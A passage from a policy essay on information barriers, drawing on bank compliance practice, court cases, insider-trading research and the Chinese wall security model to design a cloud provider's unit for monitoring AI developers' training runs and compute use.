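Compliance staff, often in a unit called the control room, know what is happening on both sides of the barrier and keep two lists of companies. The restricted list goes to employees throughout the firm, who may then trade those companies' shares only within limits or not at all. Only a few people see the watch list. Trading in the companies on it normally continues, but compliance staff examine the trades closely.

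A firm needs both lists because a ban on trading can reveal a planned takeover. If traders learned they could no longer buy shares in the manufacturer's small competitor, they might guess one was coming. The control room can put the competitor on the watch list while the plan is secret and move it to the restricted list later.

Sometimes an adviser on the private side needs help from someone on the public side, such as an analyst who knows the industry. Even asking the analyst about an obscure company could reveal that a deal is near, so the firm may have to bring the analyst "over the wall" first. NASD required a record of the analyst's name and department, the date, the company concerned and the person who asked for the crossing. After the crossing, compliance staff treat the analyst as a temporary member of the private side and check the analyst's trades accordingly.

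Compliance staff also review trades by employees and by the firm itself, investigate suspicious ones and record the results. NASD did not require a firm to record why it had put a company on a list, as long as the record named someone who could explain the decision to an examiner. Employees had to sign a statement that they understood the rules.

### How strict the law is

The 1988 requirement is now section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. Proskauer's *Broker-Dealer Concepts Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* explains that a broker must establish, maintain and enforce written procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse, taking into account the nature of its business. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalize a firm for a poor barrier without proving that anyone used a secret, but a firm with sensible procedures can comply even if a secret gets out.

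English law can be much stricter. The leading case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The accounting firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a major lawsuit, and learned a great deal about what he owned and where. Soon after that work ended in 1998, Brunei's state investment agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds. Some of that money seemed to have gone to the prince.

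KPMG set up a barrier for the new job. It chose staff who said they had no confidential information about the prince, gave them separate file servers and put its London team in a different building from the department that had done the earlier work. It also deleted its electronic files on the lawsuit. KPMG's lawyers interviewed the new team, and 146 people who had worked for the prince confirmed to the lawyers that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The lawyers could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

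The House of Lords still ordered KPMG to stop. Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, held that a former client does not have to accept any avoidable risk to his secrets, however slight, as long as the risk is real and not fanciful. Once the client shows that the firm holds relevant secrets and is working for an opponent, the firm must prove that its barrier will work. Lord Millett adopted a Canadian judge's earlier test of whether a firm had taken "all reasonable measures", but replaced "all reasonable" with "effective".

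He also thought an effective barrier should be an established part of a firm rather than something set up for one job. KPMG had drawn both teams from the same department, and people moved on and off them. Lord Hope added that there was a practical reason to act before a leak, because it may be very hard to prove afterward how the information got out, who received it and what harm it did.

A barrier can pass this test if few people know the secrets. In the High Court case *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), an accounting firm planned to merge with another firm that its clients were suing. The judge allowed the merger because only a handful of accountants had worked on the clients' case. Until the lawsuits ended, those accountants could not work in the same building as anyone involved on the other side or have professional contact with them. The judge did not ban social contact because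 he thought the risk of a leak at a Christmas party was fanciful.

A developer might not get this much protection from a cloud company. KPMG's duties were strict because it had done much the same work as the prince's lawyers. In *Glencairn v PS Inc* (2020), a glassware company tried to stop a law firm from representing its opponent, because the firm had learned the company's negotiating position in an earlier dispute. The trial judge refused to apply the *Bolkiah* test in full because the firm had never worked for the company and owed it no special loyalty, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. Unlike the glassware company, a developer gives its secrets to its own provider, but a court might see renting out chips as an ordinary commercial service.

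### What German trading records show

The best evidence on whether banks' barriers work comes from Germany, where banks can still trade with their own money. *Know Your Customer*, a working paper by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023, revised July 2026), combines two confidential sets of records from 2012 to 2017: the German financial regulator's records of every trade by banks with a German license, and the central bank's records of which banks had lent to which companies.

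They studied 47 banks and 618 listed companies. They counted a bank as a company's main lender if it had lent the company more than any other bank, or at least a quarter of the total, so a company could have more than one. They collected 39,994 pieces of company news, such as profit reports and mergers, and examined how each bank had traded in the two weeks before the news came out.

The most useful cases were unscheduled earnings news, such as a sudden profit warning, after which the stock beat or trailed the market by at least 2 percent. Outsiders find such news hard to predict. To profit, a bank would buy before good news or sell before bad news, and reverse the trade afterward. If it chose each trade by coin flip, it would get both right 25 percent of the time.

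Banks without a main lending relationship got both trades right 25.8 percent of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Main lenders did so roughly 32 percent of the time. Trades in borrowers' shares also earned an extra 0.73 percentage points per event, where the average price move was 6.5 percent.

The average amounts were small. Before unscheduled earnings news of any size, lenders tilted their trades in the right direction by about 0.002 percent of the company's shares more than other banks did. That is fewer than 1,300 shares for a company with 63 million, the average in the sample. But the 0.002 percent average includes all the times when a bank did not trade.

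Total profits better indicate what the leaks may be worth. Across all its trades, a bank earned about €400,000 more per quarter from a borrower's shares than from another company's. When Haselmann and colleagues compared the same bank and company with and without a lending relationship, the estimate doubled to about €800,000, though with less statistical certainty. A main lender had 11 such borrowers on average, so even the lower estimate comes to about €4.4 million in extra profit per quarter. The banks' trading in other companies' shares roughly broke even or lost money.

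Haselmann and colleagues found no significant advantage after lending relationships ended. If these profits came from skill, such as a better understanding of carmakers from lending to them, the advantage should have lasted for a while after a loan ended. The effect was also about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when a borrower has just given the bank a lot of information.

They also looked at news that involved two companies, such as a merger, when the bank was a main lender to only one of them. Before such news, the bank's chance of timing its trades correctly in the other company's shares rose by about 20 percentage points. Before other news about that company, the same bank did no better than anyone else. Skill is an unlikely explanation for that pattern.

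### How the secrets might cross

A loan officer could tip off a trader, but a bank's risk managers might also pass on a secret without intending to. Regulators require risk managers to know about all the bank's large risks, including loans and trading positions, so they see information from both sides of the barrier. Suppose traders have bet on a fall in a company's share price, and the loan officers learn that good news is coming. A risk manager who then orders the traders to reduce the bet has told them something valuable, even without giving a reason.

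Haselmann and colleagues found that lenders tended to close such bets before good news and to sell existing shareholdings before bad news. This fits the idea that risk managers were responsible, but a direct tip would produce the same pattern.

Some of the evidence points to deliberate misuse. Lenders built their well-timed positions with many small trades, and a bank changed how it traded a company's shares when a lending relationship began or ended. The advantage disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10 percent, the kind of news involved in nearly all the insider-trading cases regulators had published. The small trades and the missing advantage also have more innocent explanations, because small trades disturb the market price less and the biggest surprises may have surprised the lenders too.

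Other traders seem to have suspected the lenders. Traders know who is on the other side in private deals between firms, but not on an exchange. When a lender traded its borrower's shares privately, it got a price worse by about 22 percent of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

Moving proprietary traders into a separate company does not seem to have reduced informed trading much. A German law required banks with very large trading businesses to put their proprietary trading in a separate subsidiary by July 2016. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the law. The law was a weak test of separation, because it had many exceptions and left risk management in one central unit.

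The German study cannot show how much the barriers helped, because all the banks were supposed to have them and there was no group without barriers for comparison. Haselmann and colleagues measured the leaks that happened despite the barriers. Without the barriers, the traders might have made far more money.

### Why other studies disagree

Earlier studies of leaks reached different conclusions. Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman reported in 2008 that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that had borrowed from banks in the same financial group. In 2011, Victoria Ivashina and Zheng Sun found that investment firms that had joined in lending to a company traded its shares more successfully than others around major changes to the loan. But in 2012, John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu found little sign that secrets leaked from banks advising on takeovers to the banks' clients or to their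 own market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell shares.

Griffin and his colleagues used records of individual trades and argued that their results cast doubt on studies using less detailed data. US investment firms report their holdings only once a quarter. If a fund held more of a company's shares at the end of June than at the end of March, those reports don't show whether it bought the extra shares before or after a surprise in May.

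The German study is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it also used individual trades. It found leaks before mergers too, especially when the borrower was the company being sold, so the type of news does not explain the disagreement.

All four studies could be right, because they examined different people. Griffin and his colleagues studied clients and market makers, and even a dishonest adviser may gain little by tipping off a client. The German study covered trading on the bank's own account, where the bank kept the whole profit. German companies also tend to have unusually close ties to their main banks. The investment firms that Ivashina and Sun studied could both lend to a company and own its shares, and in a small firm the same people may make both decisions, so their result may show what happens when the barrier is weak or absent.

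The amount of data matters as well. Suppose that a researcher has only 100 trades by lenders to study. If the lenders have no inside information and get both trades right 25.8 percent of the time on average, chance will typically move the share in the sample by about

√(0.258 × 0.742 / 100) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points, in either direction. The 6-point advantage in the German data would be hard to tell from luck. With 10,000 trades, the typical error falls to about 0.4 points and the advantage is obvious. A study can therefore find nothing even when some secrets are leaking.

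The evidence suggests that barriers let some valuable information through, at least in banks that can profit from it directly. It does not suggest that traders routinely know what loan officers know, since even main lenders mistimed about two-thirds of their trades before surprising news.

### What examiners and prosecutors found

SEC (2012), a staff report published in September, describes the main problems US examiners found when they inspected information barriers at 19 brokerage firms, including six of the largest. Employees with confidential information often talked informally with traders and salespeople, and nobody kept a record of the conversations. At some firms, a senior executive could see one unit's confidential information while running another unit that might profit from it, with few restrictions.

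Many of the other gaps were mundane. Proskauer mentions private-side offices with glass walls that let passersby see confidential information. Some firms did not physically separate the computer staff who supported the private side, or did not check those employees' emails. Others had no system for reviewing staff who moved from the private side to the public side and took what they knew with them.

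The trading firm Virtu is a recent example of a barrier that did little to restrict access. Virtu told customers that it kept its trading for large investors separate from its trading for itself. According to the SEC's complaint, from January 2018 to April 2019 employees could see customers' names and trades with a "widely known and frequently shared" username and password (iTiger, *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*). Virtu said it had told the SEC in 2019 that too many employees might have had access, and that the problem arose while it was moving a newly acquired business into a database.

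Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) pointed out that the SEC did not accuse Virtu of trading on the information. Investment Executive reported a likely reason. The SEC said Virtu had not tracked who looked at the data, so neither the firm nor the regulator could determine whether Virtu's traders had used it.

The case ended in December 2025, when a federal judge approved a $2.5 million penalty against Virtu, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC’s Client Trade Data Case* (2025). The penalty settled the claim under section 15(g), and the SEC dropped its other claims, including that Virtu had misled customers. Virtu neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

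Morgan Stanley paid far more because the SEC found actual misuse. The case concerned block trades, in which a shareholder sells a large number of shares at once, often to a bank that resells them. The SEC charged the bank and Pawan Passi, who had run the desk that handled these sales, with fraud for disclosing sellers' plans (SEC, 2024).

FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley agrees to pay more than $249M to settle SEC charges* describes how the scheme worked. The desk told favored investors about a coming block sale. Those investors sold borrowed shares in advance, which tends to push the price down, and later replaced them with shares from Morgan Stanley. The bank could buy the block with less risk because it already had buyers. Information about some sales also reached a trading division on the public side. According to Global Trading's *Morgan Stanley hit with $249m block trade fraud fine*,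 the bank could not properly check that division's trades because it had not enforced its barrier.

In a later order, the SEC put Morgan Stanley's profits from the scheme at more than $138 million over 28 transactions. The bank paid about $249 million to the SEC and the Justice Department. Ignoring legal costs and lost customers, a bank could have expected to profit from the scheme if it thought its chance of getting caught was below about 55 percent (138/249). An internal barrier also does little to stop a desk head who is entitled to know the secret from telling outsiders.

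A barrier may also need to keep commercial pressure away from people who are supposed to be independent. In 2003, ten large Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims that their research analysts had misled investors. Some analysts had recommended shares they privately thought were bad, because their firms wanted business from the companies. The settlement barred investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay and required a lawyer or compliance officer to be present at many conversations between bankers and analysts.

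The pressure on analysts returned. In 2014, FINRA, the regulator that had replaced NASD, fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million after finding that they had used their analysts to help win a role in a planned share sale by the toy retailer Toys "R" Us. The rules on who sets the pay of a cloud company's monitoring staff may therefore matter as much as the rules on what those staff can see.

### Banks as monitors for the state

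Loan officers learn secrets while doing the bank's own business. Money-laundering checks are more like the proposed monitoring of AI training, because the bank watches its customers on the government's behalf and reports what it finds.

In the United States, a bank's software flags unusual payments, and an employee reviews each alert. If the payments still look suspicious and involve at least $5,000, the bank generally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, because a criminal who knew about it could move the money or destroy evidence. Deliberately disclosing a report can lead to five years in prison.

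The same rules let a bank share a report within its corporate group only for purposes consistent with the anti-money-laundering law. This purpose limitation is much like the one on telephone companies. A manager who circulated reports to help the sales team choose targets would violate it.

However, the secrecy covers only the report and anything that would reveal its existence, not the underlying payments. A loan officer who can see a company's account may notice that its income is falling and charge it more for credit, even if the monitoring staff have reported the same payments to FinCEN. A similar rule for cloud companies would not restrict who can see a developer's bills.

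Banks also have less reason than a cloud company to misuse these reports, because customers such as restaurants and property developers do not compete with them. The closest equivalent to Google hosting Anthropic is a large bank that handles international payments for smaller banks. The large bank has to monitor those payments for crime and may ask a smaller bank about the customers behind them, some of whom it might like to win. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to whether large banks use this information to compete for those customers.

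The best-known leak of suspicious activity reports came from the government. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and other news organizations published stories based on more than 2,100 reports disclosed by a Treasury official, who later received a six-month prison sentence. The reports showed that some banks had kept moving money for customers they had repeatedly reported as suspicious. Filing the reports had protected these banks legally while they continued to earn fees.

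### The cost of reporting too much

Banks send the government far more suspicious activity reports than it can investigate. FinCEN received about 4.6 million from banks and other financial companies in the 2023 fiscal year.

The economist Előd Takáts explained part of the reason in a 2011 model of "crying wolf". A bank faces a large fine if it fails to report a crime but pays little for reporting an innocent customer. Let p be the chance that a payment is criminal, F the expected fine for missing a crime and c the cost of a report. The bank saves money by filing whenever

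pF > c.

If a report costs $500 in staff time and the fine for failing to file one is $5 million, the bank should file whenever the chance of a crime is above 1 in 10,000. Nearly all such reports would concern innocent customers, and investigators would struggle to find the few that mattered. Raising the fine would make this worse, because the bank would then file on even weaker suspicions.

Industry figures fit this account. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 financial institutions for a 2018 study. In one year they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the institutions that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports.

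The institute had an interest in making the system look wasteful. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. A 2020 study by the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 70 percent said they had used financial companies' reports, which also include routine reports on large cash payments. The reports are useful to investigators, but banks collect a great deal of information about innocent people to produce them.

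Over-reporting would do further harm in AI, because each false alarm could draw a competitor's attention to a training run. If the report were secret, as in banking, the developer would not know that anyone had examined the run, so it could not correct a mistake or watch for signs that the provider had misused what it learned. US law also protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file, so a customer who found out about a mistaken report would have little recourse.

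Keeping a report secret from the customer makes sense when a bank customer might flee with stolen money, but there is less reason for it when a developer has declared a training run in advance and cannot easily hide thousands of chips from the company that owns them. In most cases, the government could let the provider tell the developer about a report and reserve secrecy for suspected crimes.

### Trades leave a record

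Haselmann and colleagues could detect leaks because each trade had a time, a price and a buyer or seller whom the regulator could identify. Company news had a public date, and the share price showed whether it was good or bad. They could also compare lenders with banks that had not lent to the company. Even so, nobody had previously combined the German trading and lending records for supervision, because they belonged to two different agencies.

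A regulator looking for leaks between a cloud company and its AI lab would have almost none of this evidence. A borrowed research idea leaves no such record, and no market price shows within days whether using it was the right choice. There are also few other frontier labs to compare the suspect with, and the labs hire each other's researchers and read the same papers.

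## What would an information barrier inside a cloud company consist of?

A leak from a cloud company to its own AI lab would leave few traces, so a barrier has to keep people from getting the information. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since 1989, when Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned banks' rules for market analysts into a form that a computer can enforce. "Chinese wall" is an older name for an information barrier.

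### Two rules for opening files

In Brewer and Nash's model, every file concerns one company, and competing companies form a "conflict of interest class". The computer records every file each person has opened.

The first rule covers reading. A person may open a company's file only if they have never opened a file about one of its competitors. In symbols, let y be the company that a file concerns and x its conflict class. A person may open file r only if, for every file c that they have opened before,

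x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r).

Someone new can start with any company, but that choice rules out the company's competitors.

The second rule covers writing. A person may write to file b only if the first rule lets them open it and they cannot read any file a for which

y(a) ≠ y(b) and y(a) ≠ y₀.

Here y₀ stands for sanitized information, which is disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it concerns. The rule bars anyone who can read unsanitized information about one company from writing to another company's file. Everyone may read sanitized information.

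Suppose a provider has two customers, A and B, and its own lab, L. All three train models, so they are in the same conflict class. The provider also keeps files on its electricity utility, U, which competes with none of them. Ana, an analyst, opens A's telemetry. Under the first rule, she may now open U's files but not B's or L's. Leo works in the lab and has opened the files on L and U.

A's secrets could still reach Leo under the first rule alone. Ana might write in the utility's file that demand will rise by 100 megawatts on March 1, the day A's training run starts, and Leo could read it. The second rule prevents this because Ana can read A's files and so may not write to the utility's.

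The second rule is severe because once Ana has opened files on both A and U, she cannot write to either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, pointed out how little writing the original model allows and proposed conflict classes that change over time instead.

### Why the rules do not fit a monitoring unit

A safety monitor has to check A, B and L, but under the first rule no one person may check all three. The provider would need a separate analyst for each. Brewer and Nash proved that the minimum number of people needed equals the number of companies in a class. That number is three here, and six for a provider with five large customers and a lab.

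The real number would be higher. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes about five people. Six separate posts would need 30 people instead of the five needed for one shared post. Few people can interpret the telemetry of a frontier training run, and an analyst who has followed A could not stand in for a sick colleague who follows B.

Separate analysts would also miss some violations. Suppose A runs half of a large job through a shell company, and the provider does not know who owns the shell. The provider's computer would treat the shell as another competitor, so nobody who could see A's telemetry could see the matching traffic in the shell's. Analysts also could not compare how strictly the unit treated A and L.

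Brewer and Nash met the need for comparison with sanitized information, but they left the sanitizing itself outside their model. Under the second rule, Ana cannot write even to the sanitized file, so a trusted person or program has to do it for her. They assumed sanitizing was possible if there was enough data to keep readers from working out the source. A cloud company with two or three frontier customers does not have enough. A regulator also needs to know whose run broke a rule, so the customer's name has to stay on the result. It is more practical to keep the name and remove almost everything else.

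The first rule may also be stricter than a safety monitor needs. Brewer and Nash had in mind an analyst who advises companies and could use one client's secrets to help another. A safety monitor does not advise anyone, so it can read about A, B and L without harm as long as none of the three learns anything about the others. A provider could therefore let telemetry from every customer and from the lab flow into the monitoring unit, and let only a few predefined messages out.

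Separate analysts for each developer would still make sense for the most sensitive material. If a developer had to explain a new training method, for example, one analyst could handle that developer's answers and no other developer's.

### Designing the unit

The table describes one possible design.

| Part | What the provider would do | Leak it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Have the unit's head report to independent directors, who alone can dismiss that person | Orders from managers who also oversee the lab |
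| Pay | Keep bonuses independent of cloud sales and the lab's success | Tips to the lab, and leniency toward large customers |
| Separate storage | Keep telemetry, declarations and customers' answers on the unit's own systems, with its own encryption keys | Browsing by other employees |
| Outside logs | Send an auditor a record of every file that anyone opens | Secret searches and altered records |
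| Short retention | Delete raw telemetry after 90 days unless an investigation is open | Comparisons between generations of a developer's models |
| Fixed outputs | Let only a short list of messages leave the unit | Hints in emails, reports and meetings |
| Waiting period | Bar the unit's staff from joining the lab for a year | Fresh secrets that people carry in their heads |
| Outside audit and penalties | Pay for surprise inspections and accept large fines | Breaches that the company would prefer not to find |

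The list of outputs is probably the most important part. For each declared training run, the unit might send the regulator one of three results: consistent with the declaration, inconsistent, or unclear. It would report on the same day every month, even when there were no runs, because sending a report whenever a run started would reveal the start date. The developer would get a copy. The rest of the cloud company would be told nothing unless the unit had to stop a job, in which case the operators would receive only the job's number.

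The unit's questions to the lab would need fixed wording too. If an analyst asked the Gemini team why it had not divided its training run in a certain way, the team might guess that a competitor had done so.

Without logs, an auditor could not trace a leak, just as the SEC could not at Virtu. Logs are useful only if employees cannot edit them, so the unit would have to send each entry to the auditor immediately. The auditor would also have to protect the logs, because they can reveal sensitive information. For example, if an analyst opens A's file 40 times in one night, something has probably gone wrong with A's training run.

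Short retention makes it harder to investigate an accident that comes to light years later. The provider could compromise by encrypting old records with a key that only the regulator holds.

The waiting period is also a compromise. Under Brewer and Nash's first rule, Ana could never join the lab, because the computer would keep a permanent record of what she had opened. Few talented engineers would accept a job on those terms. A year is longer than most training runs, but a new training method might still be valuable after that. The provider cannot stop Ana from resigning and joining a different developer. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from working for competitors, so A would have to rely on Ana's duty of confidentiality.

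How large the penalty needs to be depends on how likely the auditor is to find a leak. With a penalty, F, added to the lost rent, S, the earlier condition for profitable misuse becomes

G > q(S + F).

Suppose a secret is worth $100 million, the chance of discovery is one in ten, and a provider that was caught would lose $310 million in rent, as in one month of the earlier SpaceX example. The penalty would have to exceed $690 million to make misuse unprofitable. If logs and audits raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the lost rent would be enough to make misuse unprofitable without any penalty.

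### People outside the unit

Even a perfect monitoring unit would leave several groups of employees with much of the same information.

Senior executives are the hardest group to put behind a barrier. Someone has to decide whether the next 100,000 chips should go to the lab or to a customer, and needs to know what both want. At Google, the chief executive is responsible for both the cloud business and Gemini. Hiding customers' names would not help much, because an executive who knows the total supply and the lab's share can work out how much the customers are getting. The provider could leave the decision to a few named people who take no part in planning the lab's next model, but a chief executive can hardly stay out of that planning.

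Engineers need telemetry to keep the service running, as Huawei Cloud's engineers did to diagnose slow jobs. A provider could replace customers' names with job numbers and let engineers see the records only while they were fixing a fault. This would protect small customers fairly well, but an engineer would still recognize a 100,000-chip job by its size.

Planners and sales staff know customers' orders in advance, with or without a monitoring unit.

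These people could not do their jobs from behind the unit's barrier, so the provider would also need a company-wide rule that nobody may use customers' orders or telemetry to make decisions for the lab. The provider could support this rule by logging who opens the records and keeping these employees out of the lab's planning meetings. The rule would still be weaker than the unit's barrier because it relies on people not using what they know.

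### Limits on use and limits on access

Amazon's handling of data about independent sellers on its marketplace shows that a written rule can achieve little without access controls. Amazon's internal policy allowed employees to open confidential information only when their jobs required it. But according to the European Commission (2023), every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses could technically access the central system that held individual sellers' data.

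In April 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used sellers' data to develop the company's own products. In one case, they had looked at sales of a car-trunk organizer. One seller accounted for nearly all of those sales, so even figures combined across all sellers revealed that seller's sales.

Employees were only part of the problem, because software made most of Amazon's retail decisions. The Commission's preliminary view was that this software used sellers' private data to choose products, set prices and manage stock.

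Amazon first offered to stop this in July 2022. Some of the companies that commented on the offer wanted technical controls too, and the Commission agreed that it needed strengthening. In the final version, Amazon had to monitor and audit its retail arm's access to the data, and an independent trustee would check compliance and receive sellers' complaints. The Commission made the promises binding in December 2022 without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. The promise on data lasts until mid-2028.

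The penalty for a breach is 5 percent of Amazon's average daily turnover for each day it continues. Amazon's sales in 2022 were about $514 billion, so a breach in 2023 would have cost about $70 million a day. The Commission could instead impose a fine of up to 10 percent of annual turnover, as EUbusiness reported.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained similar promises a year later. The CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023) lists decisions in which Amazon may not use sellers' data, including which products to add, how much stock to hold and what prices to charge. A cloud contract could likewise list decisions in which the provider's lab may not use customers' data, covering the size of its next training run, its choice of chips, its release dates and the research it funds.

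No regulator seems to have announced a breach since then. But the trustee in the EU case answers to the Commission, not the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the controls work or leaks have gone undetected.

Google accepted a more detailed barrier in 2011 when it bought ITA Software. Travel websites used ITA's program, QPX, to find airfares, and Google planned a flight search service that would compete with them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2011) barred employees who developed or planned Google's flight search from opening the websites' business plans or QPX settings, with some exceptions. It also limited Google's use of the websites' confidential information to listed purposes, such as serving the websites, improving QPX and billing.

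Google's plan for complying with these rules needed the Justice Department's approval. The department could also inspect records, interview employees and make Google pay for an independent audit.

Some of the terms would give an AI developer little protection. The permitted purposes included "capacity forecasting", which is how a cloud company's planners learn about a developer's next training run. Employees who had seen the websites' secrets could move to any other job at Google. They did not count as having used a secret if they relied only on "unaided memory", unless they had memorized it for later use or meant to evade the rules. This exception would matter more for an AI developer than for a travel website, because it is easier to remember that a rival has rented 100,000 chips until the end of March than to remember all of a website's settings.

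The judgment expired in October 2016, and the Justice Department seems never to have publicly accused Google of breaching the barrier. This is only weak evidence that the barrier worked, because an employee who acted on a remembered secret would usually not have broken the rules.

### Relying on the company's incentives

In *United States v. UnitedHealth Group* (2022), a federal court had to predict whether an information barrier would work. UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, wanted to buy Change Healthcare, whose network carries medical claims between doctors and insurers. The Justice Department argued that UnitedHealth could use rival insurers' claims data to work out how those insurers designed their health plans.

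Judge Carl Nichols allowed the purchase. He gave weight to UnitedHealth's existing barrier and to executives' testimony that they would respect it. UnitedHealth's services business, Optum, also earned a great deal from rival insurers, which might leave if it misused their data. He thought the government was mostly speculating about misuse.

The outcome depended partly on the burden of proof. The Justice Department had to show that the purchase would probably harm competition, whereas in the *Bolkiah* case KPMG had to show that its barrier would work. A law on compute providers should, as in *Bolkiah*, require the provider to show that its barrier works, because the provider has nearly all the evidence. The argument about losing customers is also weaker for a provider that can quickly rent the same chips to someone else.

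The court did not appoint a monitor for the barrier. No misuse of rival insurers' claims data seems to have come to light since, but in February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare's systems and stole data on about 190 million people. An internal barrier does not keep out thieves, and a monitoring unit with telemetry from every leading AI developer would be an attractive target, which is another reason to delete old records.

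Live Nation, the largest US concert promoter, had a strong incentive to break the promises it made in order to merge with Ticketmaster in 2010. It made them in a consent decree, a court order it negotiated with the Justice Department. The decree restricted the use of ticketing data in the concert business and barred Live Nation from punishing venues that chose another ticket seller.

The government later alleged that Live Nation had breached the decree by threatening venues, not by leaking data. AEG (2026), a competitor in both concerts and ticketing, cites trial testimony that Live Nation threatened to move its shows "across the river" when one venue considered leaving Ticketmaster. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice (2020) told the court that venues were afraid to leave, and it withheld the names of the affected venues to protect those that had given evidence. Live Nation denied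 the allegations but accepted an extended decree with an independent monitor and a penalty of $1 million per violation.

AEG argues that monitoring failed because venues, which shared in Ticketmaster's fees and needed Live Nation's concerts, had little reason to report violations. AEG would benefit from a breakup, but the Justice Department's decision to hide the venues' names supports the argument. A developer that could not get chips elsewhere would also hesitate to accuse its provider. An auditor should therefore test a cloud company's barrier regularly rather than wait for complaints.

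The Justice Department and a group of states sued Live Nation again in 2024. The Department agreed to settle in March 2026, but many of the states continued the trial and won a jury verdict in April (Common Dreams, *'Decades in the Making'*, 2026). Live Nation is still challenging the verdict, according to Law360's *Live Nation Cites 2nd Circ. Eyewear Ruling In Fighting Verdict*. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) lists the federal settlement and the states' attempt to break up the company among the proceedings for 2027.

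The proposed settlement would raise the penalty to $5 million per violation. Live Nation's annual revenue is more than $25 billion, so it takes in $5 million in less than two hours. The settlement would also let rival ticket sellers connect to Ticketmaster's systems and would restrict Ticketmaster's use of the data it receives from them for eight years.

AEG objects that senior executives who make competitive decisions could still see this data, subject only to a compliance plan that the Justice Department reviews. Rivals would get no notice and no chance to object. If a cloud company's barrier had the same exception, the executives who choose the lab's next project could read cloud customers' training plans.

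## How little information does a safety check need?

One way to protect developers from a weak information barrier is to collect less, because a provider cannot leak data it never collected. How much less the provider can collect depends on what the regulator wants to know. The table starts with the check that requires the least information.

| What the regulator wants to know | What the provider needs | Is telemetry enough? |
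|---|---|---|
| Did a customer's total compute pass a threshold? | Bills | Yes, and bills alone give an upper limit |
| Is a job training or inference? | Readings from chips, power cables or the network | Usually, in small tests |
| Does a job match what the developer declared? | Readings and the declaration | Partly |
| Did the developer run the required safety tests? | Code, data and test results | No |

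### Counting chip-hours

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and rated billing records as ready for use. It also found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. A provider's count of chip-hours would be such a check.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider keeps a running total of each customer's compute use and sets internal warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the identity and ownership checks loses access. The provider keeps the warnings to itself and reports to the government only if the customer fits a high-risk profile, for instance because it is on a US trade blacklist, has unclear funding or wants far more compute than today's leading models need.

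With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a customer running 32,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would trigger the warnings on about day 46 and day 73 and reach the threshold on about day 91. The provider would usually know much sooner, because customers negotiate such large orders in advance. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, since most customers use far less or far more than the threshold.

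A customer's total compute use gives the provider almost no new information, because the provider already has the bill. But the total is an imprecise measure of how much compute went into training a single model. Egan and Heim noted that a developer may use two to four times as much compute as its final training run takes, because engineers experiment along the way. A customer that has used 10^26 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To prove that, the customer would have to explain how it divided its compute, which is more sensitive information than the bill.

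To catch customers that split a run between providers, Heim and colleagues wanted each provider to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A provider that hosted only half the run would then still notice a cluster fast enough to pass the threshold within months.

### Telling training from inference

A customer with 32,000 chips may be training a model or running a chatbot. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a monitor could tell the difference without seeing code or data.

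In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari ran 162 programs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. They recorded nine of the chips' built-in readings once per second. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 trained a model, 352 ran inference and 185 did something else, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video.

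They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. On new runs, it classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

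Power draw is a useful clue because training takes more computation per token than inference, but the classifier also needed patterns over time. In a separate test on one type of chip, 101 of 286 non-training jobs had a balance of computation and memory traffic typical of training.

The classifier was more than 99 percent accurate on each chip model even when Rahman and Tajdari had trained it only on the other eight. But many of the same programs ran on several models, so it had probably been trained on programs that were also in the test. When they held back whole programs from training instead, average accuracy on ordinary jobs was 97.6 percent.

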